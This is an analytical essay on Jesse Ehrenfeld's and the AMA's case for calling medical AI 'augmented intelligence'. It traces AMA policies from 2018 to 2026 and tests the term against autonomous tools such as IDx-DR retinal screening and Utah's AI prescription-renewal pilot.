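# Jesse Ehrenfeld's case for "augmented intelligence" in medicine

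## Who Ehrenfeld is and how the AMA adopted the term

Jesse Ehrenfeld is an American anesthesiologist and former president of the American Medical Association (AMA). He argues that medicine should use the term "augmented intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because AI should assist physicians' judgment rather than replace it.

People who say "augmented intelligence" mean the same algorithms that everyone else calls AI, but they add a view about who should decide. Much of the dispute is about whether a physician looks at the case. With a *human in the loop*, a person reviews an AI output and can change it before it affects a patient. In an example from *Future of Health*, a 2024 report the AMA wrote with the consultancy Manatt Health, a patient has a painful, swollen leg, software picks out an unexpected nodule on the X-ray, and a radiologist then examines it. *Autonomous AI*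 reaches a clinical conclusion or takes a clinical action without a physician reviewing that case first. For example, software might use a photograph of a diabetic patient's retina, taken in a family doctor's office, to decide on the spot whether the patient needs an eye specialist. If no physician looks at the picture, the system is autonomous. The same software could be used either way, depending on how the clinic arranges the work.

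### The AMA and why its wording matters

The AMA is the largest organization of physicians in the United States, with more than 270,000 members when Ehrenfeld became president. The *Constitution of the American Medical Association* (2025) makes the House of Delegates "the legislative and policy-making body". According to the AMA's *About the House of Delegates*, the delegates come from more than 170 societies and meet twice a year. The AMA's advocacy must follow their votes. The AMA pursues its policies through federal and state legislation, lawsuits, public campaigns and seats on the bodies that set standards and accredit institutions.

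Terms adopted by the AMA's House of Delegates soon reach lawmakers. In *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, the AMA's board called the association's early AI policies "the bedrock" of its AI advocacy, including its lobbying of congressional committees. Madara (2018), the association's chief executive at the time, sent the first of those policies to the National Science Foundation in *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. He also asked federal agencies to agree on common terms, because loose terms in digital medicine had "created difficulties in the regulatory, payment, and coverage arena".

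Payers, meaning insurers and public programs such as Medicare, have a more direct reason to care because the AMA maintains CPT, the codes American physicians use to bill for their services. The AMA's *Augmented intelligence in medicine* lists a taxonomy of AI services among the resources for those codes. How the AMA classifies software can therefore affect how physicians bill for using it.

### Ehrenfeld's career and his post at Aidoc

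Ehrenfeld joined the AMA's Board of Trustees in 2014, chaired it in 2019–20 and served as the AMA's 178th president in 2023–24. According to AMIA, the American society for medical informatics, he was the first AMA president with board certification in clinical informatics, the subspecialty concerned with health data and software. He was also editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Medical Systems*. Because he builds and studies medical software, his case for "augmented intelligence" is unlikely to come simply from fear of the technology.

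He has been connected with the term since the House first voted on AI, in June 2018. In the AMA's announcement of the result, Ehrenfeld, then a board member, predicted that AI combined with "an irreplaceable human clinician" could outperform either one alone. His wording closely follows a 2017 article by Jonathan Chen and Steven Asch in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which the board had quoted in its report to the House. Researchers have since tested the prediction.

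In January 2026 Ehrenfeld became chief medical officer of Aidoc, a company that sells clinical AI to hospitals. Its main product, aiOS, sits between a hospital's imaging systems and its electronic medical records. It uses algorithms to search scans for signs of disease and helps clinicians decide which cases to take first. Aidoc (2026) reported a reach of more than 1,600 hospitals and 100 million analyzed cases when it announced the appointment. Axios reported that the company was seeking "breakthrough" status from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, for a product that triages several abdominal conditions.

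Ehrenfeld has a financial interest in this argument. He is an executive of Aidoc, which earns money when hospitals buy AI for their physicians to use, and a hospital persuaded that AI should assist physicians is a likely customer. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, made nearly the same argument in the announcement, calling AI a "force multiplier" for physicians. This doesn't show that the argument is wrong, and Ehrenfeld had been making it for more than seven years before he took the job. But since January 2026 he has spoken as a company officer, whereas in his earlier statements as an AMA officer he represented physicians, who have their own stake in not being replaced.

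### The 2018 report and policy

Before 2018 the AMA had no policy specifically on AI. Its trustees thought this left the association "at a strategic disadvantage" in public debate. They brought the House of Delegates a paper titled *Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* (Report 41 of the Board of Trustees), and the House adopted its recommendations in June 2018 as Policy H-480.940.

In the report, which Madara enclosed with his letter, the board described artificial intelligence as a collection of computational methods for building systems that "perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence". The board gave image recognition, natural language processing and machine learning as examples. It called "augmented intelligence" the more appropriate term in health care because it reflects what clinicians can do when they combine these methods with their own decision making.

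The board supported this by arguing that, for the foreseeable future, medicine would be dealing with "narrow AI" "that augments human intelligence". A bill then before Congress distinguished narrow AI, which handles a particular application, from "general AI", which would match people across cognitive, emotional and social behavior. Three experts had told a House of Representatives subcommittee in February 2018 that general AI was decades away.

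That last step does not follow, because the range of tasks a system can do does not determine whether a person checks its work. The bill's examples of narrow AI included self-driving vehicles, which are meant to do the driver's job. The retina software described above is even narrower, and it decides without a physician. The argument also relied on a forecast about general AI, so it could weaken as the technology changed.

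In 2018 the AMA could say that "augmented intelligence" fit the facts as it understood them. That year its long-range planning council wrote in a background paper, *A Primer on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence*, that "current algorithms do not result in autonomous decisions". The council defined augmented intelligence as an "alternative conceptualization" of AI centered on its assistive role. The AMA's House of Delegates filed the primer for information but did not adopt it as policy.

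H-480.940 itself is modest. It commits the AMA to:

- help set priorities for health care AI;
- bring practicing physicians into its design, validation and implementation;
- promote AI that is clinically validated, transparent, reproducible and built around its users, with safeguards against bias and for patients' privacy;
- encourage education about what AI can and cannot do;
- explore legal questions such as liability, and press for professional and government oversight.

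The policy does not define augmented intelligence or require a physician to review what an AI system produces. The AMA's House of Delegates adopted the term by using it in the policy's title and opening sentence.

The idea was much older. *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a 1962 report by the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, described using computers to make people better able to deal with complex problems. None of the 36 references in the AMA board's report is to Engelbart's work, so the report gives no evidence that the AMA took the idea from him.

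There is better evidence of IBM's influence. The board quoted "a technology company" that preferred "augmented" to "artificial", citing IBM's 2016 response to a White House request for information. IBM was promoting the word at the time, and in a sponsored article, IBM (2017) contrasted systems that "enhance and scale human expertise" with attempts to replicate human thought. It was also selling its Watson system to hospitals as decision support, so it had a commercial reason to reassure physicians. At the AMA's 2017 Interim Meeting, all seven of the association's councils met with experts from IBM Watson and from the Human Diagnosis Project, which pools physicians' opinions on difficult cases. The board clearly knew IBM's usage and drew on it, but it is unknown whether anyone from IBM suggested the word to the AMA.

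### From 2019 to the definition now in use

In June 2019 the House added a second policy, H-480.939, which covers payment and liability. The AMA's *Augmented intelligence in health care* (2019) summarizes both policies. Under them, payment for clinical AI depends on clinical validation, high-quality evidence and a fit with decision-making "familiar to physicians". The AMA opposed making the use of AI a condition of a physician's license or payment. It also held that AI should enhance, not replace, human intelligence and the relationship between patient and physician.

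The same policy has a clause on "autonomous AI systems with clinical applications", namely screening, diagnosis and treatment. The delegates decided that developers of these systems must accept liability for harm caused directly by a system failure or a misdiagnosis. Only a year earlier, the planning council had written that algorithms made no autonomous decisions. The House was now setting terms for AI that did, under the heading of augmented intelligence.

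In 2023 the AMA also applied the term to software that insurers use to review claims and requests for prior authorization (an insurer's approval before treatment). The House called for tighter oversight of this "augmented intelligence" and wanted a person to examine the patient's records before any denial. The AMA later cited reporting by ProPublica that tools at the insurer Cigna had denied 300,000 claims in two months, with an average review of 1.2 seconds. Since such software doesn't assist the treating physician's judgment and can overrule it, the AMA was using "augmented intelligence" here simply as its own term for AI.

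That November, during Ehrenfeld's presidency, the board approved a set of principles on oversight, transparency, generative AI (systems that produce new text or images), privacy, bias, liability and insurers' use of algorithms. Ehrenfeld said in the AMA announcement that they would guide the association's dealings with the administration, Congress and industry. The House had not yet voted on a policy of its own.

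At the June 2024 meeting, the Texas delegation proposed making "augmented intelligence" the preferred term in health care. The resolution, printed in the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* (2024), applied the term to AI "whether assistive or fully autonomous" but stated that AI should not replace physicians' reasoning. MDedge reported that delegates intensely debated this resolution, another on insurers, and the trustees' report, but reached no consensus. Some delegates doubted that physicians could disclose their use of AI to patients when physicians often cannot tell which parts of their record software contain it. According to the AMA, the House referred the Texas resolution along with the trustees' report and took up a revised report in the fall.

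On November 12, 2024, the House adopted most of that revised report, with amendments, as Policy H-480.931. The delegates wrote that "with few exceptions, there generally should be a human in the loop" in medical decision making, someone able to intervene or override the model. They also required points in the process where a "qualified human" steps in, defined as a licensed physician who can provide the same service without AI. The greater the possible harm to the patient, the earlier the physician's judgment should come. These requirements are much firmer than anything in the 2018 policy, although "few exceptions" and "generally" leave room for some autonomous AI.

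Apart from a few words, the AMA's current definition of augmented intelligence is the one its planning council gave in 2018. It describes augmented intelligence as a way of thinking about AI that puts its role as an assistant first and stresses that "its design enhances human intelligence rather than replaces it". The definition is based on what a system is designed to do, and leaves open whether a physician reviews each result.

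### Adoption by other medical bodies

Other physicians' organizations have adopted the idea more readily than the term. The American College of Physicians, which represents 163,000 internists, related specialists and trainees, published an ethics paper on AI in August 2026. In its announcement, ACP (2026) said that AI tools should "augment clinical decision-making" and preserve physicians' judgment, which is close to Ehrenfeld's position. But the paper's title uses the term "artificial intelligence", as does the announcement throughout.

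The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, adopted the term in its first statement on the subject. WMA (2019) called augmented intelligence "a more appropriate term" in health care, a phrase the AMA's board had used a year earlier, and its glossary definition matched the AMA primer's almost word for word. The rest of the statement used "AI" to mean augmented intelligence.

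The WMA withdrew that text in October 2025 and replaced it with a statement on "Artificial and Augmented Intelligence", which defines each term separately. WMA (2025) still favored the "augmented" framing, partly because it helps physicians in "more effective advocacy" with policymakers who use "AI" to mean artificial intelligence. The new statement also defines a "physician-in-the-loop" rule, under which a licensed physician must review all AI outputs before they affect a patient's care. But in the preamble, the WMA accepted that AI "may perform independently" in specific, well-defined tasks, as long as humans remain accountable. These two positions seem to conflict for clinical tasks, because an AI is not performing independently if a physician must review every output first.

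## Ehrenfeld's arguments for keeping physicians in charge

Ehrenfeld has made his case in speeches, interviews and columns since 2018. In them he describes how hospitals use AI now, predicts what AI will be able to do, and makes demands of developers and regulators. Even if the software became much better and his descriptions went out of date, a demand that every patient have a physician to turn to could still stand.

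### Why a physician and a machine together

In early 2020, at the AMA's State Advocacy Summit in Florida, Ehrenfeld explained the term by saying that "machines are not acting alone but rather in concert" with physicians, who guide them. Robeznieks, in *Why health care AI can’t replace medicine’s human component*, covered the talk for the AMA. (The article is undated, but Ehrenfeld was chairing the board, and a billing code that took effect in 2021 was due "next year".)

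This description probably fit most clinical software of the time, though another speaker at the summit had developed a system that diagnoses an eye disease without a specialist's review. Ehrenfeld then predicted that medicine will continue to have a human component, "which cannot be replaced". The description doesn't establish that prediction. Hospitals might keep physicians involved because the software needs them, or because of law, billing rules or habit, all of which can change. Ehrenfeld needs a reason why care would get worse without the physician.

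In 2018 Ehrenfeld predicted that a clinician and AI together can outperform either alone. If he is right, that would be a reason to keep physicians in charge. The best argument for the prediction is that physicians and software make different mistakes. Suppose each misses ten cancers in a hundred, and no cancer is missed by both. Together they could in principle find all hundred. But the physician would have to accept the software's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and only experiments can show whether physicians do this.

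Ehrenfeld gave a different reason in a 2023 AMA interview, *ChatGPT, AI in health care and the future of medicine*. He said AI should be "a copilot but not an autopilot" because even the most advanced algorithms "still can't diagnose and treat diseases". Taken literally, this was already false, since the FDA had in 2018 authorized the eye-screening system to make a diagnosis on its own. Ehrenfeld made a more careful point about ChatGPT passing the US medical licensing exam. He writes questions for that exam and knows they describe textbook cases, which real patients rarely match. Two people having the same operation may also want different things from it, and he said an algorithm will still give "a generic answer".

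Ehrenfeld's claim about what algorithms can do was based on the software of 2023 and quickly became outdated. His point about patients' goals has held up better, since someone does have to find out what the patient wants. But conversational software can ask, so this point also depends on whether patients would rather tell a person.

### When the data run out

Ehrenfeld (2025) argued in *Prioritizing humanity in our AI future*, a May column, that AI models make predictions from data and can't be expected to predict well where data are scarce, and that human judgment has to "fill the gaps". The first claim describes how the models work, while the second is a demand about who should take over. The strongest form of the argument is that a physician who has never seen a disease can still reason from anatomy, examine the patient again, order a test or wait a day, whereas a model trained on few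 similar cases has little to go on.

A case from an emergency department shows what this requires of the physician. Mayo Clinic Platform quotes a clinician whose team treated a patient for a nosebleed. The bleeding had stopped and the patient was ready to leave when the team noticed a slight wobble in the patient's walk. A brain tumor had caused vomiting, which had caused the nosebleed.

Suppose the hospital had discharge software trained on 50,000 nosebleed visits, five of them caused by brain tumors. If it recommended sending everyone home, it would be right 99.99% of the time. To catch the next tumor, a physician would have to notice the wobble, which nobody had entered in the record, and see that it didn't fit a simple nosebleed. The physician would also have to realize that the software had no information about it, and then delay the discharge against advice that had been right thousands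 of times.

So the argument requires a physician who examines the patient independently and knows what information the software used. A physician who only reads the software's recommendation will miss whatever the software missed. Ehrenfeld seems to recognize this. In July 2023 he told Politico that to supervise AI he must know that it is there, understand its outputs and be able to step in, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘Physicians who use AI will replace those who don’t,’ AMA chief says*. At a conference that year, he described a case of his own in which the patient's electronic record lacked a crucial piece of information that came out only in a conversation before surgery (Taschetta-Millane, 2023). Records can have such gaps for common diseases too.

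The weakness in this argument is that physicians also have little experience of rare diseases. The emergency clinician worried about having "anchored too soon", or settled on the first explanation that fit. Physicians' judgment varies even on common problems. Chad McClennan, chief executive of the ultrasound AI company Koios Medical, told Fortune (2024) that in his company's research, physicians looking at the same breast scans disagreed more than 30% of the time about whether to do a biopsy. McClennan sells an alternative to physicians' judgment, so the figure deserves some caution. Still, while a shortage of data is a reason to distrust the software, it takes further evidence to show that the physician would do better.

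The argument also covers less of medicine than Ehrenfeld needs, because it gives no reason to have a physician check the result where data are plentiful. In the same column he wrote that AI can detect disease "earlier than humanly possible", which suggests that a human is not the obvious backup for some tasks.

### What patients see in their doctor

In that column Ehrenfeld also warned that patients may come to see physicians as "interpreters of algorithmic outputs" instead of expert decision-makers, and he insisted that AI should always enhance what physicians bring. He had put this more simply in 2023, when he said patients need to know that there is a human "on the other side".

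Besides the worry about status, there is a practical one. Patients tell physicians things they have told nobody else, and they may stop if they think the physician is only passing on a machine's decision. Both the physician and the software would then have less information about the patient.

Ehrenfeld's evidence on patients' attitudes is weaker than it looks. In the 2023 AMA interview, he cited a Pew Research Center poll in which 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI for tasks such as diagnosis and choosing a treatment. But a provider who relies on AI is a physician using AI, which is the arrangement Ehrenfeld favors. The poll shows discomfort with AI in medicine generally, but doesn't show that calling it "augmented" makes patients more comfortable.

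Patients who see their physicians as interpreters of algorithmic outputs could also be right. McClennan told Fortune that his company tells radiologists who are overtreating people to let the machine look at the scan, then review and sign the report "and be done with it". A radiologist who worked that way all day would be close to such an interpreter. If Ehrenfeld wants patients to see physicians as decision-makers, hospitals have to give physicians enough time to make decisions.

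### Errors that nobody notices

At the 2020 summit, Ehrenfeld compared medical AI with aircraft. Everyone can see when a badly designed plane crashes, but a badly validated algorithm, he said, could "harm millions of lives before anybody notices". This prediction is one of his better arguments, because many hospitals can install the same software and repeat the same error. The harm may consist of diagnoses that come a few months late, with no single event to investigate.

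The argument supports testing software before hospitals use it and monitoring it afterward. It gives much less support to having a physician check each case. Suppose an algorithm misses a disease in 10% of the patients who have it, but in 20% of those from one ethnic group. If a physician sees five patients a year from that group with the disease, the algorithm will miss an average of one a year instead of one every two years, and the physician won't notice the difference. An analyst who examined 5,000 such patients would find about 1,000 misses instead of 500, and would notice at once. The physician might still save an individual patient by catching a miss, and reporting it might start an investigation.

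Even individual errors are hard to catch when they are rare. A 2026 Smithsonian Magazine article describes radiologists evaluating AI decisions, the vast majority of which are correct. Paul Yi, a radiologist at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, said this takes "a whole mental rewiring".

Ehrenfeld has also asked for AI tools to be validated. At a 2023 forum, he listed four questions that physicians ask about a new tool: whether it works, whether insurance will cover it, who is accountable if something goes wrong, and whether it will work in their own practice. He wanted clinical evidence of the kind physicians expect for a drug, and testing on diverse patients. He also supported a new approach at the FDA, because rules written for hardware don't suit software that can change as it learns. But he didn't want the new rules to burden developers too much. Jeffrey Shuren, who then ran the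 FDA's device center, said at the forum that the agency was unlikely to have the staff to evaluate every medical algorithm itself, according to the AMA's *As health care AI advances rapidly, what role for regulators?*.

In 2023 Ehrenfeld expected the FDA to be much stricter with AI that makes a diagnosis or recommends a treatment. Instead, on January 6, 2026, the agency relaxed its requirements for software that supports clinical decisions (Goodman and Morgan, 2026, *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*). Ranji adds, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, that the FDA did this by narrowing the criteria under which such software counts as a medical device. That leaves more of the checking to hospitals and physicians, who are badly placed to find the hidden, widespread errors that worried Ehrenfeld in 2020.

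### Who answers for a mistake

Ehrenfeld set out his view of liability most fully in 2023, when a federal proposal would have made physicians solely liable for harm if they relied on an algorithm in a clinical decision. He thought liability should instead fall on whoever is "best positioned to mitigate the harm". That would usually be the developer, the organization that installed the software or the one that bought it. A developer, unlike an anesthesiologist, can inspect the data behind an algorithm. Legal scholars similarly argue that whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply should pay for the harm, because that gives them a reason to prevent it.

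He also argued that if physicians carried all the liability, they would avoid the tools, which would "kill the market". He told TechNation, a magazine for people who manage medical equipment, that many companies shared his concern, though one might expect manufacturers to welcome such a rule.

This is in slight tension with the rest of his case. The more power physicians have to overrule the software, the more often they could have prevented the harm. One could hold developers responsible for hidden defects and physicians responsible for ignoring plain warning signs, but many cases would fall in between. In the nosebleed example, a lawyer could blame the software for recommending discharge or the physician for missing the wobble.

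Accountability also doesn't require a physician in every case. At the 2020 summit, the eye-screening system's developer said that a company whose AI does a specialist's work has to assume liability for it. A patient harmed by autonomous AI would then have someone to sue. The need for someone to answer for errors justifies clear liability rules, but it is a weak reason to insist on a human in the loop. The AMA called for such rules again in 2026, when it announced a framework for clinical AI liability.

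### Paperwork and the physician shortage

Ehrenfeld wants AI to take over clerical work first, and much of his case rests on that priority rather than on the limits of AI. He told Politico that it frustrates him to turn from a highly trained physician into "a data entry clerk". In the 2023 AMA interview he said that half of physicians reported burnout and one in five planned to leave medicine within two years. AI that writes notes and fills in forms would let physicians look at their patients instead of their screens. Ehrenfeld told TechNation that replacing clinical decisions "doesn't seem to be the right place to start".

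This part of his case is the easiest to accept because it would hold even if AI diagnosed better than physicians. The main risk is that the tools won't save any time. Ehrenfeld calls electronic health records "a cautionary tale" because the government subsidized them heavily and developers built them largely without physicians' direct input.

Ehrenfeld's best-known prediction is that AI will never replace physicians, but physicians who use it will replace those who don't. He repeated it in early 2024 at the ViVE health technology conference. He also said there that AI would change everything in medicine, but "I just can't tell how or when", according to Robeznieks in *AI is already reshaping care. Here's what it means for doctors*.

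The second half could be true even if the first half is false. Physicians with AI could do better than physicians alone but no better than AI alone. A hospital could also use AI to do the same work with fewer physicians. So far the evidence from radiology is mixed. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (April 2026) notes that the number of US radiologists has grown, because working with AI made them more effective and increased demand for them. But it also reports that the country's biggest public hospital system could soon replace some of its radiologists.

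The shortage of physicians causes more trouble for his position. In the 2025 column, Ehrenfeld wrote that the United States can't train enough physicians to meet the need over the next decade, and he had told the ViVE audience that practices needed AI tools "yesterday". Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute draws a different conclusion from the same shortage. According to Close Concerns' *CES 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026), she said at the CES technology trade show in January 2026 that many people would rather augment clinicians than use autonomous AI, but that the health system doesn't have the workforce to do so.

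Suppose physicians spend a third of their day on paperwork and the rest with patients. If AI did all the paperwork, they would have 50% more time for patients, a large gain that supports Ehrenfeld. But as long as a physician must review every case, the number of physicians still limits how many patients can get care. In a town with no physician, saving physicians' time elsewhere may not help at all, and the realistic alternative to AI alone may be no care. Ehrenfeld's argument from the physician shortage is strongest where physicians have too much to do.

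### His position since joining Aidoc

The public record since January 2026 is thin. STAT interviewed Ehrenfeld that month about the FDA's new guidance and his reasons for joining an AI company. *He went from AMA to a loaded AI startup* (Aguilar, 2026) quotes one sentence from the interview: "The system is going to implode if we do not reengineer it." The CES schedule listed him on a panel about AI agents, but Close Concerns' notes on that panel name the AMA's John Whyte and attribute nothing to Ehrenfeld. In March he gave a keynote at the health technology conference HIMSS. According to HIMSS TV, he spoke about lessons from scaling AI across 1,700 hospitals in 19 countries.

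In a podcast for the firm Oxeon, Ehrenfeld repeated the line about physicians who use AI. He also distinguished administrative AI from clinical AI, which affects diagnosis and triage and carries a different kind of risk. In an interview that Aidoc published for Pride Month, he said that AI should flag the urgent scan and coordinate the next step so that physicians can be present with patients. He said that earning a frightened patient's trust is "human work, and it always will be". He also said AI could give a small rural hospital the same triage as a major academic center.

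Ehrenfeld's basic position hasn't changed, but the emphasis has. In 2023 he wanted AI to start with paperwork. He now promotes clinical AI, which Aidoc sells, but a radiologist still reads the scans that the software flags. He also seems to rely less on the claim that physicians are better at diagnosis. In 2023 he called algorithms too narrow to replace a clinician's judgment. In the Aidoc interview he granted that a machine can read an image faster than he can, and defended the physician's role on grounds of trust and understanding. That interview was mostly about patients' experience of care, so it is weak evidence that his view of diagnosis has changed.

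Aidoc's products may test Ehrenfeld's position more than his interviews do. In June 2026 the FDA gave the company's AI for reading chest X-rays a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but is not an approval. The feature would generate preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). Software that flags urgent scans changes the order of a radiologist's work. If it also drafts the report, the radiologist starts from the software's conclusions, and Ehrenfeld's warning about physicians becoming interpreters would apply to his own company's customers.

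## Whether the term fits AI that acts without a physician

The AMA's term "augmented intelligence" is hardest to apply to products that complete a task without a physician, unlike software that drafts a chest X-ray report for a radiologist to sign.

### The complaint about the wording

In 2026 the radiologists Renato Cuocolo and Merel Huisman published a paper in *European Radiology* about the claim, made by many clinicians and policymakers, that AI will augment physicians' work and not replace it. In *Augmented AI and AMA Thinking* (2026), on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy, Bruce Quinn took up their criticism and asked whether the AMA's version of the claim was wishful thinking. He had ChatGPT look for examples and remarked that it had "replaced, rather than augmented" his own work on the search.

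Cuocolo wants physicians involved, though he objects to a name that implies they always are. In *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a review published the same year, he and his coauthors favored "physician-in-the-loop designs" and warned that trainees could lose skills by relying on AI.

Quinn's joke was about ChatGPT replacing him at one task, and he still had a blog post to write. Physicians can likewise lose tasks to AI and keep their jobs. So Ehrenfeld could be right that AI will never replace physicians, even if it replaces them at reading a certain kind of image.

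When software does a task with no physician looking, calling it "augmented intelligence" wrongly suggests that a physician is involved. The AMA can avoid this mistake by broadening the term to include such software, but then patients and legislators can't tell from the term whether a physician looked at the case.

### A diagnosis without an eye specialist

At the 2020 AMA summit where Ehrenfeld said that machines in health care do not act alone, the ophthalmologist Michael Abramoff presented the best-known test case for that claim, an eye-screening system he had developed called IDx-DR. Robeznieks reported that it was the first AI application the FDA had cleared to diagnose diabetic retinopathy autonomously and on the spot. The disease damages the blood vessels of the retina and can cause blindness, often without early symptoms.

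A staff member in a primary care office photographs the patient's retinas. The software checks that the pictures are good enough, then reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient doesn't and should be tested again in a year. No specialist looks at the photographs. In the trial behind the FDA's decision, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes, the system correctly identified about 87% of those who had more than mild retinopathy.

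IDx-DR can fairly be said to augment family doctors. They usually can't grade a retinal photograph to a specialist's standard, and the system lets their offices offer a test they couldn't offer before. They also remain in charge of the patient's diabetes care. The system works "in concert" with a physician in the sense that a physician's office orders the test and acts on the result.

However, the same would be true if the office emailed the photographs to an ophthalmologist. The family doctor would get an answer that he or she couldn't have produced, but we would say the ophthalmologist made the diagnosis, and nobody would call the ophthalmologist "augmented intelligence". If IDx-DR counts as augmentation because it helps the practice as a whole, it's hard to think of useful medical software that wouldn't count.

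The term fits IDx-DR even less well under the AMA's own rules. Under its November 2024 policy, the "qualified human" who should be in the loop is a physician able to provide the same service without AI. Most family doctors don't meet that standard for reading retinas, which is why they would want the system. IDx-DR therefore has to be one of the "few exceptions" the delegates allowed for. The exception is reasonable, but it is odd to use "augmented intelligence" for a system exempt from the rule that a human is in the loop.

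IDx-DR is no longer an unusual case. Oxipit sells software that can report, without a radiologist, on chest X-rays it classifies as normal. HLTH (2026) calls it a "deployed-at-scale autonomous AI product". Sectra, which makes the systems hospitals use to store and view scans, acquired Oxipit in March 2026. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), the physician-scientist Eric Topol and the Harvard AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar called for radiologists and AI to divide the work clearly, with AI handling some cases entirely.

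### Prescription renewals in Utah

IDx-DR reaches a conclusion and leaves treatment to others, but in Utah, software has also begun to handle treatment. Under a pilot project with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the company Doctronic gained authority for its AI "to renew prescriptions independently", according to *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a resolution for the AMA (Tyroch, 2026).

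Under the terms announced in January 2026, a patient in Utah goes to a website, which retrieves the patient's prescription history. The AI asks the kind of questions a physician would ask before a renewal and, if the answers raise no concern, sends the prescription to a pharmacy. It can renew about 190 common drugs but can't start a new one. The safeguards include:

- the exclusion of painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and injections;
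- referral to a physician when the software is unsure;
- malpractice insurance that covers the AI;
- physicians' review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software can issue them without a physician's prior approval.

Ehrenfeld wanted AI to start with paperwork, and renewing a prescription can look like paperwork. But LaTasha Seliby Perkins, who spoke for the American Academy of Family Physicians at the AMA's June 2026 meeting, said that refills for conditions such as high blood pressure and depression "are not merely administrative transactions". This seems right for at least some drugs. A patient on a blood pressure drug may have developed kidney trouble since the last visit, and a refill request is often the physician's only prompt to check.

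The term fits this pilot even less well than it fits IDx-DR. A physician wrote the original prescription, but after the first 250 renewals, no physician needs to order the AI's assessment or approve its result. If the pilot frees physicians for other patients, it does so by replacing them at this task.

The dispute was still unresolved in the second half of the year. After the June meeting, John Whyte, who succeeded Madara as the AMA's chief executive, published an op-ed about the pilot in the *Salt Lake Tribune*. In August, Owens (2026) wrote in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that autonomous AI care in Utah was about to expand rapidly without "any real regulatory backbone in place".

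Tyroch describes two other proposals, which would go beyond a pilot. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a House bill, explores letting FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs. The Cicero Institute, a Texas policy group, has written a model state law for an autonomous AI "provider". If states passed such laws, software that the AMA calls augmented intelligence could have legal standing close to a physician's.

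### How the AMA classifies autonomous AI

The AMA has known about the problem since at least 2019. On May 31 of that year, Madara wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency then preparing a plan for AI standards. In a footnote, AMA (2019) explained that it used "artificial intelligence" and "augmented intelligence" interchangeably but preferred "augmented" because machines "should be designed to complement humans". The footnote ends: "Assistive and autonomous AI are considered part of augmented intelligence."

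The AMA's definition in the footnote therefore includes AI that acts without a physician, so the term no longer distinguishes such software from software that assists one. Yet in the same letter, Madara rightly asked for "shared and consistent definitions" of assistive and autonomous systems, because regulators, payers and users need to know which is which.

The AMA does have a vocabulary that can. Appendix S of CPT, its billing code set, sorts software by the work it does on the physician's behalf:

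- **Assistive** software detects something clinically relevant but doesn't analyze it or draw a conclusion. An example is a program that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. A physician interprets the image and writes the report.
- **Augmentative** software analyzes or measures data in a clinically meaningful way. From a CT scan of the heart, for instance, it can estimate how much a narrowed artery restricts the flow of blood. A physician still has to interpret the result and report on it.
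- **Autonomous** software interprets the data and reaches a clinical conclusion without a physician taking part at the time. The code for automated retinal screening, which covers systems like IDx-DR, belongs here.

Appendix S further divides autonomous software into three levels by how much it leaves to the physician. At the lowest level, the software suggests a diagnosis or treatment and a physician must carry it out. At the next, it starts the process but alerts the physician, who can override it. At the highest, it begins managing the patient and the physician must take the initiative to stop it. IDx-DR is near the bottom of this scale, while the Utah renewals look closer to the top, since the prescription goes out unless somebody intervenes.

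Appendix S is one of the AMA's frankest documents on AI that acts without a physician, because it includes a class for autonomous AI. Discoveries in Health Policy misses this class when it treats the appendix as another case of the AMA insisting that AI only augments. But the appendix doesn't fit easily with the letter to NIST, where autonomous AI such as IDx-DR counts as augmented intelligence, because the code set puts it in a different class from augmentative software.

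The choice of term matters because the AMA attaches different duties to different kinds of software. Its 2019 policy requires developers of autonomous AI to accept liability for misdiagnoses, and its 2024 policy directs clinics to disclose when patients are dealing directly with AI. A physician who knows only that a product is "augmented intelligence" can't tell which duty applies.

The Mayo Clinic has also had trouble distinguishing its preferred term from "artificial intelligence". *What's in a name?*, a 2020 study from the clinic, reports that it had adopted "augmented human intelligence", but that people there often used the two terms interchangeably.

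### What the AMA decided in 2026

The AMA produced a lot of text on autonomous AI in 2026, some of it policy that the House of Delegates adopted and some only proposals by individual members.

The most restrictive text was a proposed resolution that Roxanne Tyroch, a physician, submitted in March to the AMA's section for private practice physicians. It called for model legislation declaring that AI would not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. It also called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license physicians, from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers".

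In June, the House adopted a milder resolution. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that delegates told the AMA to seek laws and regulations for AI used in "autonomous or semiautonomous circumstances", including diagnosis, prescribing and care management. Such tools must work within the physician-led team "at the direction of the treating physician", and have auditable data showing that they are safe and effective. They must also respect continuity of care and follow relevant rules on liability and documentation. On licensing, the delegates asked for a study of "emerging concepts" and their possible effects on the profession and patients, and did not adopt a ban in that resolution.

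Tyroch wanted laws against AI acting as a substitute in prescribing, whereas the adopted text sets conditions under which AI could prescribe. Requiring a treating physician's direction would still rule out some uses. IDx-DR probably meets this requirement, because a physician can order the test without reviewing the photograph. The Utah pilot probably doesn't, unless the original prescription counts as a direction to keep renewing it.

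The House was stricter about insurers' use of AI. It opposed replacing physicians' review with autonomous or semiautonomous AI in coverage decisions, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). That article also describes the June policies as establishing that AI should be an assistive tool "rather than an autonomous decision-maker". This is accurate for coverage decisions but too strong for the resolution on clinical AI, which sets conditions for autonomous tools and so doesn't rule them out.

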